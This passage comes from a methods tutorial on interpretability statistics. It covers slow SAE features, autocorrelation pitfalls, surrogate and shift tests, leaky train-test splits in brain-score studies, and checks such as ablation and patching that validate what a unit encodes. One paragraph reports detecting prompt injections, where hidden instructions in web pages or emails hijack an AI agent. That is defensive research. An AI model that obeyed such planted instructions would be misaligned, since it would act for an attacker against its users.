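Despite their short memories, the slow features carry a lot of information about subject matter. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from five subjects and trained a classifier to name the subject at each token, scoring it from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). On Gemma-2-2B, the memories of the slowest 1% of features scored 0.80, compared with 0.56 for a random 1% and 0.83 for all the features together. When memories with learned fractions were added to a finished SAE, its slowest 1% scored only 0.55 or 0.56, so the features and their timescales apparently have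 to develop together.

Very little of this slowness comes from the language model, judging by a comparison of the slow features' memories with the token-by-token values that feed them. The SAE's own averaging turns weak, scattered evidence about the subject into a steady signal. On the scale where lower is smoother, the memories scored 0.05 on Pythia-160M and 0.03 on Gemma-2-2B, while the values feeding them scored 0.21 and 0.26, less smooth than an ordinary SAE at about 0.15. In one text made of four sentences on different subjects, the average similarity between memories was 0.57 higher within a sentence than between sentences. For the values feeding them, the difference was 0.03.

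The same question arises in an experiment on *prompt injection*, where a web page or email contains hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. Luo and colleagues ran Gemma-2-2B on records of agents at work and trained a classifier to detect an injection at the last token of the suspicious text. They then applied the same classifier up to 350 tokens later. Its accuracy fell towards chance with ordinary SAEs or fast features, but it kept a clearer signal with slow features. A memory that keeps 92% of its value per token has about 0.02% left after 100 tokens, so features like the published examples can't have held the signal for 350. Only features that keep close to the permitted maximum of 99.9% per token could have, since at that rate 70% remains after 350 tokens. Otherwise the features must have become active again because the residual stream still contained traces of the injection.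 Luo and colleagues suspect that both memory and renewed activity contribute.

They also compared their method with Temporal Feature Analysis. On Gemma-2-2B, the Persistent SAE explained 73% of the variance and Temporal Feature Analysis explained 62%, even though the latter's attention layer added about a billion parameters and the Persistent SAE added only 16,384. Lubana and colleagues did not find that Temporal Feature Analysis explained less variance than ordinary SAEs, but they trained on twice as many tokens, and a method with so many more parameters may need the extra data.

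### The closest match to a history term

A history term for a single unit has a fixed weight, applies that weight to the unit's own earlier value, and does not use the current value, which the regression predicts. Few of these methods meet all three conditions.

| Method | Source of the contribution from the past | Weights fixed across tokens? | Uses the current activity to select or scale the past? |
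|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto 500 tokens | Whole layer | No | Yes |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Whole layer | No | Yes |
| Temporal SAE | None once training is over | – | – |
| Persistent SAE | The feature's own earlier values | Yes | No |
| Lagged correction to an SAE | The feature's own value at one lag | Yes | No |

The lagged correction by Luo and colleagues comes closest. The Persistent SAE meets the same conditions, but its fraction $d_j$ sets the weights on both the past and the present, and training adjusts $d_j$ to better reconstruct the whole layer. The lagged correction has a separate weight for each feature at each lag, estimated after accounting for the current token's features.

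It would become a full regression with context and history terms if it predicted the feature's own next value and its covariates included the earlier text.

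## Avoiding false results from slowly changing signals

Two unrelated series often correlate strongly if both change slowly. Suppose a unit switches on at token 400 of a 1,000-token document and stays on, and a covariate such as a topic label switches on at token 600. Their correlation is 0.67. The usual significance test treats the 1,000 tokens as separate observations, so it would give a very small p-value. But each series changed only once, so the document provides about one observation of whether the changes are related. If the covariate had switched off at token 600 instead, the correlation would have been −0.67.

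The statistician Udny Yule called such results "nonsense correlations" in 1926. *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) recounts Yule's example, a correlation between mortality and the share of marriages that the Church of England conducted.

### How many independent observations a text contains

One remedy is to replace the number of tokens with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would determine the correlation equally well. *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) traces the idea to work by Bartlett in 1935. If two series of $n$ tokens are unrelated, the variance of their correlation $r$ is approximately

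$$\mathrm{var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\Big[1 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1} \rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k)\Big]$$

where $\rho_x(k)$ and $\rho_y(k)$ are their autocorrelations at lag $k$. In a first-order autoregressive series, each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus new noise. The autocorrelations of two such series are $a^k$ and $b^k$, where $a$ and $b$ are the lag-one correlations. The sum then gives

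$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

If both series have a lag-one correlation of 0.9, 1,000 tokens count as only about 105 independent ones, and a correlation must reach about 0.19, rather than about 0.06, to be significant at the 95% level. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) notes that the ordinary test holds if either series has no autocorrelation, because $ab$ is then zero. In a real-data example from *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022), 480 monthly values count as only about 50 or 25, depending on the location.

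The formula assumes that autocorrelation decays exponentially, which may not be true of text. Luo and colleagues found that persistence along a feature's direction falls roughly as the lag to the power −0.32. Suppose two series have autocorrelations that are 0.5 at lag one and fall at that rate. For each 1,000-token document in a large collection, the formula gives 600 effective observations, but summing over all the lags gives only about 80.

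Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, surveyed about 30 papers that compute statistics on individual turns of conversations with language models, and found that 26 did not correct for dependence between turns. In Schessl's own data from 202 conversations, 81 associations between a measured property and a label such as manipulation passed an uncorrected test, but 34 of them (42%) failed after correction. The associations that still passed replicated more often on held-out conversations (57%) than those that passed only the uncorrected test (30%).

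The 42% may be too high, because Schessl's formula, $n(1-r)/(1+r)$, uses the lag-one correlation, $r$, of only one series. It matches the formula above only if the other series has a lag-one correlation of 1, so it is usually too strict. For running totals with $r = 0.93$, it reduces 11,639 turns to 435. If the label had a lag-one correlation of 0.5, the formula with both correlations would give about 4,300.

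Schessl also used a bootstrap that needs no such formula and works for documents too. The researcher draws whole documents at random with replacement, keeping each document's tokens together, then recomputes the correlation and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the correlation is. The documents must be independent of each other. Schessl's conversations may not have been independent, because they came from only five users.

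### Neurons that follow the price of Bitcoin

Harris simulated ten neurons with slowly drifting firing rates over 200 trials, along with two unrelated behavioural variables. One variable alternated between two values in blocks of 50 to 70 trials, and the other drifted slowly, as the firing rates did. In all 1,000 simulations, a regression on the firing rates predicted each variable significantly by the ordinary test.

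*Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) showed the same problem in real recordings. Of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice, about 70% correlated significantly with the price of Bitcoin at the time of recording, compared with 4.9% for a series of random numbers. After a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests, 35% still correlated significantly with the price. Removing the slow trends from the prices greatly reduced the number of significant neurons, while removing the faster fluctuations slightly increased it. Someone who tests 16,000 SAE features against one slow label in a few long documents should also expect many false discoveries.

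According to Harris, a correlation between two time series is a relation that holds across repeats of the experiment, not across time points within a single repeat. For a language model, the natural repeats are documents. If a unit really responds to French, the same regression weight should predict its activity in documents left out of the fit.

### What each surrogate keeps and destroys

A researcher can also compare the real correlation with correlations from *surrogate data*, artificial data that keep properties such as slowness but remove the relation being tested. The result is significant at the 5% level if fewer than 5% of the surrogates give a correlation as strong as the real one. Shuffling individual time points isn't good enough, because it also removes the slowness. In Meijer's data, this shuffling left 41.5% of neurons significant.

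A *circular shift* moves the unit's values along by some number of tokens and wraps the end around to the start. It keeps every value and nearly all the autocorrelation, but destroys the alignment with the covariate. But it also joins the document's last value to its first, which creates a sudden jump if the unit has drifted. In Harris's simulations, this jump made the shifted series worse predictors than the real one, which produced many false positives.

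A *linear shift* avoids the jump by discarding the ends. The researcher correlates the middle section of the covariate with the simultaneous section of the unit's activity, then with sections up to $N$ tokens earlier or later. Harris proves in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) that if the two series are independent and the shifted one is stationary, the unshifted correlation is among the top $m$ of all $2N+1$ with probability at most $m/(N+1)$. With $N = 19$, the unshifted correlation must exceed all 38 shifted ones to be significant at the 5% level.

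The linear shift gave false positives in under 3% of Harris's simulations. It detected every real relation with the block variable and 89% of those with the drifting one. Its false-positive rate on Meijer's neurons was 4.2%. Text may need a larger $N$, because a unit that follows the topic loosely could correlate best at a shift of a few tokens.

Both kinds of shift can give a false result when the unit and the covariate each depend on position in the document. Suppose both are unusually high for the first 50 tokens of every document. Any shift breaks that alignment, so the unshifted correlation is higher than the shifted ones even if the unit and the covariate are related only through position.

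Pairing the unit's activity with *covariates from other documents* deals with this case. It preserves both series, including their dependence on position, and removes only the relation between them within a document. The covariate from another document is also high for its first 50 tokens, so the surrogates contain the same positional correlation, and the real correlation has to exceed it. Neuroscientists call this session permutation, and Harris recommends at least five recording sessions. A language-model study can use thousands of documents, cut to the same length. Meijer's version, which took prices from other dates, gave 5.6% false positives.

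Pairing fails when a property of whole documents affects both series. If half the documents are contracts and half are novels, and the contracts have both longer sentences and higher activity in the unit, swapping covariates between the two genres will make sentence length look relevant. Swapping only within a genre solves this if the researcher knows the genres. Slow drift is harder to handle, because a drift that spans a whole document counts as only one observation in any of these tests. The only way to get more evidence is to add documents.

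*Phase randomization* expresses the series as a sum of waves, keeps the size of each wave and randomizes its timing. This preserves the autocorrelation but destroys the alignment and shape of the series. Harris found many more false positives with this method than with the linear shift, because it makes the end of the series meet the start and adds fast fluctuations. A version with wavelets produced fewer false positives, but still substantially more than the linear shift. Phase randomization is particularly unsuitable for SAE features, because the randomized copy would be a continuous wave with negative values, which no feature can have.

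Researchers can also use *history terms as a control*. They predict each series from its own past and correlate only the residuals. This keeps what is new at each token and removes the slow part, whether drift or a real response. The method fails when the model of the past is too simple. In Harris's simulations, a first-order model left visible trends in the neurons' activity, and false positives remained. A unit that switches on abruptly for a paragraph would probably cause the same problem. According to Harris, removing autocorrelation before a linear-shift test can't add false positives.

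None of these surrogates can test a history term itself. If a unit's activity is autocorrelated for any reason, its real past will predict its present better than its past from another document will, so a significant result would show only that its activity changes slowly.

### Randomizing the text

The most reliable test in Harris's comparison requires the experimenter to generate one of the series at random. This is easy with a language model. For each text, the researcher could decide at random which paragraphs to translate into French and then average the unit's activity over each paragraph. If the unit ignores French, the actual choice of paragraphs should predict its activity no better than other choices the same random procedure could have produced. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* calls these randomization tests almost foolproof. Unlike the other surrogate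 tests, they also support a causal conclusion.

It is harder to test whether a unit follows one covariate beyond what another explains, for example French beyond sentence length. Ordinary pairing doesn't work, because the two covariates are related within each document. Harris describes an approximate test for this. For documents $i$ and $j$, let $P_{ij}$ remove from the unit's activity $Y_i$ everything that the sentence lengths in either document could explain linearly. With $X_i$ for the French covariate, $\rho$ for a correlation and $N$ for the number of documents, compute

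$$G_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[\rho(X_i;\,P_{ij}Y_i) - \rho(X_j;\,P_{ij}Y_i)\Big]$$

If French adds nothing, $G_i$ averages zero across documents. A t-test can check this when the distribution of $G_i$ is roughly symmetric.

### Why random splits leak

Scoring a regression on held-out data isn't enough to prevent nonsense correlations. Harris repeated the simulations with unrelated series and counted how often the neurons appeared to improve predictions on held-out trials.

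| Held-out trials | False positives, block variable | False positives, drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks of consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Always later than the training trials | 1% | 61% |

Choosing held-out trials at random does worst because most of them have immediate neighbours in the training set. In a first-order autoregressive series with a lag-one correlation of 0.9, the average of a token's two neighbours explains about 90% of the variance at that token. A regression without the neighbouring values can predict about as well if its covariates identify the neighbourhood, as thousands of SAE features easily could. *Open reviews* (2025) points out that this leak affects natural language as well as brain recordings. Holding out blocks of consecutive tokens reduces the leak, but a chance relation between two drifting series can persist from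 one block to the next.

All of a document's tokens should therefore be on the same side of the train-test split, along with any copies or translations of it and other chapters of the same book. In experiments that repeat the same words after different openings, all the repeats should be on the same side too. The inner split used to choose the ridge penalty should follow the same rules, because otherwise information will leak across it and distort the choice of penalty.

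### A model with no words that predicts brain activity

Researchers often measure how well a language model's activations predict brain activity in people who read or hear the same text, and call the result the model's *brain score*. Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models in an influential 2021 study. GPT2-XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, scored highest and, in one dataset, accounted for all the variance not due to noise in the recordings. The study used shuffled splits, so sentences from one passage could be in both the training and the test data.

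*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same three datasets. In Pereira, a brain-imaging (fMRI) dataset, 9 people read 96 passages in one experiment and 6 people read 72 in another. Each passage had three or four sentences, with one scan per sentence. In Fedorenko, electrodes recorded from 5 people as they read 52 eight-word sentences. In Blank, 5 people listened to 8 stories during fMRI, with a scan every two seconds.

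To measure the leak, Feghhi and colleagues built a model with no linguistic content, the *orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model* (OASM). It starts with one covariate for each time point, equal to 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Smoothing then spreads each 1 over nearby time points, but only within the same passage, sentence or story. Neighbouring sentences of a passage therefore have similar covariates, and sentences from different passages have none in common. A regression on these covariates can capture only the similarity between brain activity at nearby times.

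Under shuffled splits, this was enough to rival or beat GPT2-XL.

| Data | OASM's score compared with GPT2-XL's | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that OASM also explains | Variance GPT2-XL adds, as a share of OASM's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira, experiment 1 | Higher | 81.5% | 15.3% |
| Pereira, experiment 2 | Higher | 62.7% | 37.7% |
| Fedorenko | 91.6% as high | 56.8% | 57.8% |
| Blank | 103.6 times as high | – | – |

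The comparison slightly favors OASM, because Feghhi and colleagues chose the amount of smoothing that scored best in each dataset. The overlap also doesn't prove that all of GPT2-XL's shared predictions were spurious, because sentences in a passage share a subject and the brain may respond to it. The results from splits that kept each passage, sentence or story together are more direct evidence. OASM can't predict a passage it hasn't trained on, because that passage's covariates are zero throughout the training data.

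With those splits, GPT2-XL explained only 3.2% and 3.7% of the variance in the two Pereira experiments, though that variance includes noise that no model could predict. The ranking of its layers nearly reversed, with correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 between the layers' scores under the two kinds of split, so a researcher who used shuffled splits to choose a layer would have tended to choose a bad one.

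Simple properties of the text accounted for most of what remained. In Pereira, a sentence's position, its length and fixed vectors for its words explained 81% and 90% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. In Fedorenko, the word's position in the sentence explained 82%. Adding an untrained GPT2-XL to sentence position and length did not significantly improve predictions in Pereira. In Blank, even the trained model did no better than a constant prediction. The datasets are small, and Feghhi and colleagues caution that the gap between simple and complex features might be larger with more data per participant.

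Hadidi, Feghhi and Song have since extended their analysis to more models, methods and datasets in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025). They report that shuffled splits contributed to influential but spurious findings. Positional signals and word rate performed competitively with trained language models and fully accounted for the predictions of untrained ones.

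Decoders of language from brain recordings can take a related shortcut by using the length of a recording to help identify the sentence. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced recordings of the brain's magnetic fields with random noise of the same duration. Because length was still informative, a decoder that accepted inputs of varying length ranked the correct next token first 66.3% of the time. They then used fixed three-second windows and kept all participants' recordings of the same speech on the same side of the split between training and test data. Accuracy on noise fell to near chance, while real recordings still identified the correct stretch of audio, from a pool of over a thousand, 44% of the time in one dataset. The real recordings did contain information about the speech, but the original accuracy didn't measure how much.

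OASM would make a useful control for language-model units, with tokens in place of scans and documents in place of passages. If it predicts a unit's held-out activity, the data split is leaking information from the training set into the test set.

### When history terms remove a real effect

History terms can also hide a real effect of context. *Robust point-process Granger causality analysis in presence of exogenous temporal modulations* (Casile, Faghih and Brown, 2021) simulated networks of four neurons in which an outside influence made every neuron's firing rate rise and fall once per trial. A GLM with history terms but no covariate for the influence reported 26% of the nonexistent connections as real, because the history terms captured the influence's effect. In a simpler simulation, one of the false connections ran from a neuron to itself, which would look like carry-over. Adding a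 separate baseline for each time window of the trial cut the false positive rate to 3.2%, and both models found about 94% of the real connections.

For text, the equivalent is a separate baseline for each range of positions in the document. These baselines only capture influences that occur at the same position in every document, so they don't account for changes of topic.

Even an exact covariate can lose its effect to a history term. (In the earlier noisy-covariate example, measurement error was to blame.) Suppose a unit's activity is the sum of two parts with equal variance. One part copies a French covariate with a lag-one correlation of 0.98, and the other follows an unrelated, unmeasured property of the text with a lag-one correlation of 0.9. Nothing carries over. With unlimited data, the regressions give:

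| Covariates | Weight on French | Weight on the unit's previous value | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | – | 50.0% |
| Unit's previous value | – | 0.94 | 88.4% |
| French and the unit's previous value | 0.15 | 0.87 | 89.0% |
| French now, French one token ago and the unit's previous value | 1 | 0.90 | 90.5% |

Adding the history term cuts the weight on French from 1 to 0.15, although French accounts for half the unit's variance. This happens because the unit's previous value already includes its response to French at the previous token, and whether the text is French rarely changes from one token to the next. Including the previous value of the French covariate restores the correct weight. The French covariates still add only about 2 percentage points to the variance that history explains, so the variance unique to context is a poor guide to the size of a slow effect.

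In a recurrent cell, history terms also remove any effect of context that passes through the cell's own past. If $y_t = 0.9\,y_{t-1} + 0.1\,\text{French}_t$, a long French passage raises the cell's value by 1, but the regression gives French a weight of 0.1, which is only the immediate effect. Dividing this weight by one minus the history weight gives the full effect, $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$.

Because history terms can both prevent false results and hide real ones, it is best to report the analysis with and without them:

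1. Fit the same three regressions as for unique and shared variance, with the position in the document among the context covariates and the same lags for context as for history.
2. Record the weight on the covariate of interest with and without the history terms, and the variance that each regression explains on held-out documents.
3. Resample whole documents to get a range for each result, and compare the context-only fit with fits to covariates from other documents.

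If the covariate beats the pairings with other documents and keeps its weight when history terms are added to the regression, slow drift is an unlikely explanation. If it beats the pairings but loses its weight, the relation is probably real, but the regression can't separate it from other slow influences, and the next step is to change the text. If it doesn't beat the pairings, there is no good evidence of a relation, even if the weight is large.

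### Checklist

- Measure the autocorrelation of both the unit and the covariate at many lags.
- Base uncertainty on the number of independent documents, not the number of tokens.
- Keep each document and its near-copies on one side of every split.
- Include position in the document among the covariates.
- Compare the result with covariates from other documents of the same kind.
- Check that OASM predicts nothing on held-out documents.
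- Report the effect of context with and without history terms.
- Randomize the text wherever the question allows it.

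## Showing what a unit encodes

A large context-driven share shows that the text determines much of a unit's activity, but not which property of the text is responsible. If a covariate for French explains 60% of a unit's variance, the unit could still be responding to accented letters, to France as a subject, or to words that are rare in mostly English training data, because all of these tend to occur with French. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) treats describing a component and validating the description as separate steps. Validation can start with quick checks on ordinary text and end with interventions on the network.

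### A claim that could fail

The claim "this unit is about French" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that, on text that wasn't used to find the unit, its value is above 2 on at least 90% of the tokens in French passages, and at least 90% of the tokens where it is above 2 are in French passages.

The claim needs both percentages. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of an image neuron that is active on pets. Of six test images, the neuron is active on the two of dogs and the one of a cat, but not on those of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

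| Description | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | Share of activating images that fit | Images that do both, as a share of those that do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A description can get a perfect score in the first column even if it is too narrow, and in the second even if it is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues call these two shares precision and recall. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* swaps the names because it predicts the label from the neuron, not the neuron from the label.

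Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring a description. They made the correct labels too narrow or too broad, and either change should lower the score. Only five methods passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap in the last column, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. The method of checking only the strongest examples failed because it measures only the second column.

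A fair test therefore needs tokens from the unit's whole range of activity. Suppose a researcher splits a million tokens into three bands and labels a sample from each. (The numbers are invented.)

| Unit's activity | Tokens in the band | French tokens in the sample | Estimated French tokens in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 980,000 | 0.5% | 4,900 |
| Weak | 15,000 | 30% | 4,500 |
| Strong | 5,000 | 95% | 4,750 |

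Someone who checked only the strong band would find that 95% of its tokens are French and probably call the unit a French detector. Over the whole range, only 46% of the active tokens are French, and the unit is active on only 65% of French tokens. The zero band needs the largest sample, because 0.5% of 200 labels is a single token. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses a related method, importance sampling, to choose which images to show human raters evaluating descriptions of vision neurons. Importance sampling cut the labelling cost about 30-fold.

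Descriptions that look good on a few examples often fail a broader test. Other researchers had used GPT-4 to describe 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and score each description. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the phrases that fitted its description, and only 50% of the phrases that activated it fitted the description. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

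The original scores did not predict these results (their correlation with F1 was −0.1). GPT-4's score used ten excerpts per neuron, five where the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. For example, a neuron might be active only on "2000" but be described as active on "2000 and 2001". Random excerpts will almost never contain "2001", so this half-wrong description can get a perfect score.

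### Testing rival descriptions

In *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018) trained an LSTM with 256 units to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time. They examined the five contexts in which each unit was most active and found a recognisable pattern for about 40 units. One, which they named the word unit, often peaked at the ends of words. It also peaked after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly".

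This unit might respond to the end of a familiar word, or it might reflect the network's prediction that a space comes next. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez compared its activity with the probability the network gave to a space and found a correlation of only 0.08 over the training text. The unit also didn't peak at a closing bracket, which a space usually follows. They concluded that it more plausibly responds to familiar words.

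The correlation is good evidence against the prediction account, but I think it also weakens the one they prefer. Spaces often follow completed words, so the activity of a unit that reliably peaked at the ends of words should correlate with the probability of a space at well above 0.08. Either the peaks are less regular in the full text than in the one sentence they plotted, or the activity between peaks varies a lot. Correlating the unit's activity with a label for completed words would test their description directly.

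The same study shows how splitting a score can reveal another description of what the network encodes. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez trained a classifier on the network's activity to find boundaries between the meaningful parts of words. Its F1 score was 53% overall, but 69% on boundaries where a word could have ended, as in "drink+ing", and 28% on others, as in "dis+like". The network had apparently learned mostly where words can end.

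If a unit seems to encode French, the main alternative explanations are that it responds to the current token's identity, its position in the document, its rarity, or a prediction that the next token will be French. A researcher can test for position by placing the same French passage early and late in a document, and for rarity by using rare words from other languages or random tokens. Wong and colleagues had to discard nearly all their candidate language features after comparing them with random tokens.

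One could also add the rivals to the regression as covariates, but they are strongly correlated with French in ordinary text, so the regression would have trouble separating their effects from that of French. It is better to find or write texts on which the rivals make different predictions.

### Minimal pairs and new kinds of text

A *minimal pair* is two texts that differ in only one relevant property. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", where the correct next verb is "are" for the first and "is" for the second. If a unit's value differs between the two, its activity depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, or on something that always changes with it, such as the final "s".

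*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* includes a neuron that is active on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. The token is the same in each language, so it can't explain the difference. But Go programs also differ from others in their punctuation and in what they are used for, and either could explain it. Comparing the same short function written in Go and in a similar language would reduce these differences.

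The French neuron needs this kind of test because, in text that isn't French, it is also active on French names and other tokens strongly associated with France. The table shows what four descriptions of the neuron predict for texts chosen to distinguish between those descriptions.

| Text, and where to measure the unit | The text is French | The subject is France | The next token will be French | Accented letters are present |
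|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comma in a French sentence about Japanese cooking, with no accents | High | Low | High | Low |
| A comma in an English sentence about Paris | Low | High | Low | Low |
| The colon in an English sentence that introduces a French quotation about Japan | Low | Low | High | Low |
| A comma in a Spanish sentence about football, with accents | Low | Low | Low | High |

Each description predicts a different pattern, so even a few dozen sentences of each kind could rule some out. A real unit may fit a combination of them. If its activity is 8 in the first row, 3 in the second and near zero in the others, it depends mostly on the language and partly on the subject.

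The next step is to test the unit on new kinds of text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* identified its language neurons using proceedings of the European Parliament, so formal debate is a possible confound. A French detector should also be active on French recipes, novels and text messages.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, automated a test of this kind. For each SAE feature, a language model read 15 excerpts that activated the feature and wrote 10 similar texts. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of those new texts that activate it. Most of the features they tested in Gemma 2 2B had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

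The generated texts don't seem to be the problem. Human raters who didn't know where each text came from judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its activating examples, compared with 83% for real activating examples. One known cause of low sensitivity is *absorption*, where a general feature such as "maths" doesn't activate because a narrower one such as "algebra" activates instead.

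This test may miss units that depend on earlier text. Tian and colleagues cut each excerpt to 10 tokens on either side of the activating token and kept only features that were still active on at least 90% of their shortened excerpts. This filter, together with a required minimum number of examples, removed 79% of the features in the largest SAE. A feature that becomes active only after 50 tokens of French would probably have been removed, so testing such a feature requires longer passages.

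### Comparing with probes and networks that know nothing

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. It may succeed because it has learned the task itself, which a *control task* can reveal. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, such as red or blue, and trains a second probe of the same kind to predict those labels. If the first probe identifies French with 95% accuracy and the second predicts the random labels with 90% accuracy, the first may be recognising individual words instead of the language.

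Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a phrase fitted a description, using either the neurons whose own descriptions were most similar to that description or, as a baseline, randomly selected neurons.

| Neurons available to the probe | F1 with the most relevant neurons | F1 with random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

A probe on 16 random neurons does almost as well as a probe on 16 relevant ones, so a successful probe on many units is weak evidence about what any one of them encodes.

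A single unit with a threshold can't memorise much, but picking the best unit from many can still inflate its score. A Pythia model with 70 million parameters has about 12,000 MLP neurons, and the one that best separates French from English will score well partly by luck, so it should be retested on documents that weren't used to choose it. If the baseline is a network with random weights, the chosen neuron should be compared with the best of that network's 12,000 neurons rather than their average.

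Random networks are a demanding baseline for SAEs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on versions with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature and used the description to judge which marked tokens had activated the feature. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but the gap was larger in small models. Scores were close to chance in a control that replaced each token's input with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

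A random network can do this well because it still represents each word consistently. A feature that is active only on *maison* is easy to describe and may exist without any training. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $v$. A feature that is active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers. In the random ones it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way.

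A feature that stays active on commas and numbers in French text should have high entropy. However, the noise control also had high entropy, so a high value only rules out a feature that responds to a single word. Running the minimal pairs on both the trained and the random network is a stronger comparison.

### Information the network has and information it uses

All these tests concern what activates a unit. Even if a unit passes them, the network may not use the information it encodes. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* reports that 229 neurons in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model separated German from English with an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point in training. For most of them, replacing the neuron's activity with its average on English text had no noticeable effect on the model's predictions.

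Many of these 229 neurons had lost their selectivity for German by the end of training, so they aren't evidence of 229 unused German detectors in the finished model. The most important neuron detected German accurately before the rest of the network depended much on it. Its F1 score reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13 (the 13th saved copy of the model), but replacing its activity at checkpoint 20 raised the prediction error on German by only 0.4%. By checkpoint 100, the increase was over 10%.

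To test whether a network uses a unit, a researcher can remove, replace or amplify the unit's activity.

Removing a unit's activity is called *ablation*. The simplest version sets the unit to zero, but zero may be outside the unit's normal range. Suppose a neuron is at 5 on English text and 8 on French. Setting it to zero on English text gives later layers a value they never normally receive, which may make the network's predictions worse even if those layers ignore the difference between 5 and 8. Setting the neuron to 5 on all text removes only that difference. If the network uses the difference, its predictions should get worse on French but not on English.

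When removing a neuron has no effect, the result is hard to interpret because other neurons may carry the same information. Suppose two neurons, $a$ and $b$, are both 1 on French text, and a later layer computes $\min(1, a+b)$. Removing either neuron leaves the result at 1, but removing both changes it to 0. Such redundancy may be one reason zeroing the French neuron did far less damage in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, which has about 40 times as many neurons as the smallest one. A researcher can check for redundancy by removing the most selective neurons in progressively larger groups.

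In *patching*, the researcher copies a unit's value from the network's run on one text into its run on another. Huang and colleagues used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it has in the 2010 version of the prompt should change the answer from 2024 to 2011. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested carried the concepts named in the neurons' descriptions.

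The patched value is natural for the neuron, but the other neurons still represent 2023, so the combination may be unnatural. A negative result may also mean that many neurons represent the year together. To test the French unit, a researcher could take its value at a comma in a French sentence and patch it into the English translation at the corresponding comma. If the network uses the unit to represent the language, French words should become more likely.

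Patching can also show how a unit affects the output. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* separates a direct effect from an indirect one:

1. Run the model normally and save the activity of every layer after the German neuron.
2. Run it again with the neuron at its English average, but restore the saved activity in the later layers. Any change in the output is the neuron's direct effect.
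3. Run it with the neuron at its English average and nothing restored, and save the later layers' activity.
4. Restore the neuron's normal value and patch in the activity from step 3. The change is now the indirect effect.

The German neuron directly made common German tokens more likely and left common English ones almost unchanged. It also acted indirectly, by enabling later neurons to complete common German sequences of three tokens. Removing its activity more than doubled the model's error on a set of such sequences, but the researchers had selected sequences that depended on the neuron. Both "detects German" and "makes German continuations more likely" can therefore be correct descriptions, the first of what activates the neuron and the second of its effect.

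**Amplifying activity.** *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes an experiment on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers multiplied one neuron's activity by factors from 0 to 2. For most of the questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. For the Dallas question, they also scaled six groups of neurons, choosing a factor between −4 and 4 for each. All the groups except the one labelled "state" changed the top answer as expected. The single-neuron result is more convincing, because large or negative factors may produce values that never occur on real text, and choosing the factor afterwards makes it easier to find an effect.

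**Matched random units.** Almost any change to a network has some effect, so the researcher should make the same change to other units and compare the results. These units should come from the same layer and have similar activity on French text and similarly large output weights. With 99 matched units, the French unit would have the largest effect on French only about one time in a hundred if it were typical. The effects on English need the same comparison. Chien and colleagues found that removing the slowest units from their LSTM did less overall damage than removing random units. Without that comparison, they could have overestimated the slow units' importance.

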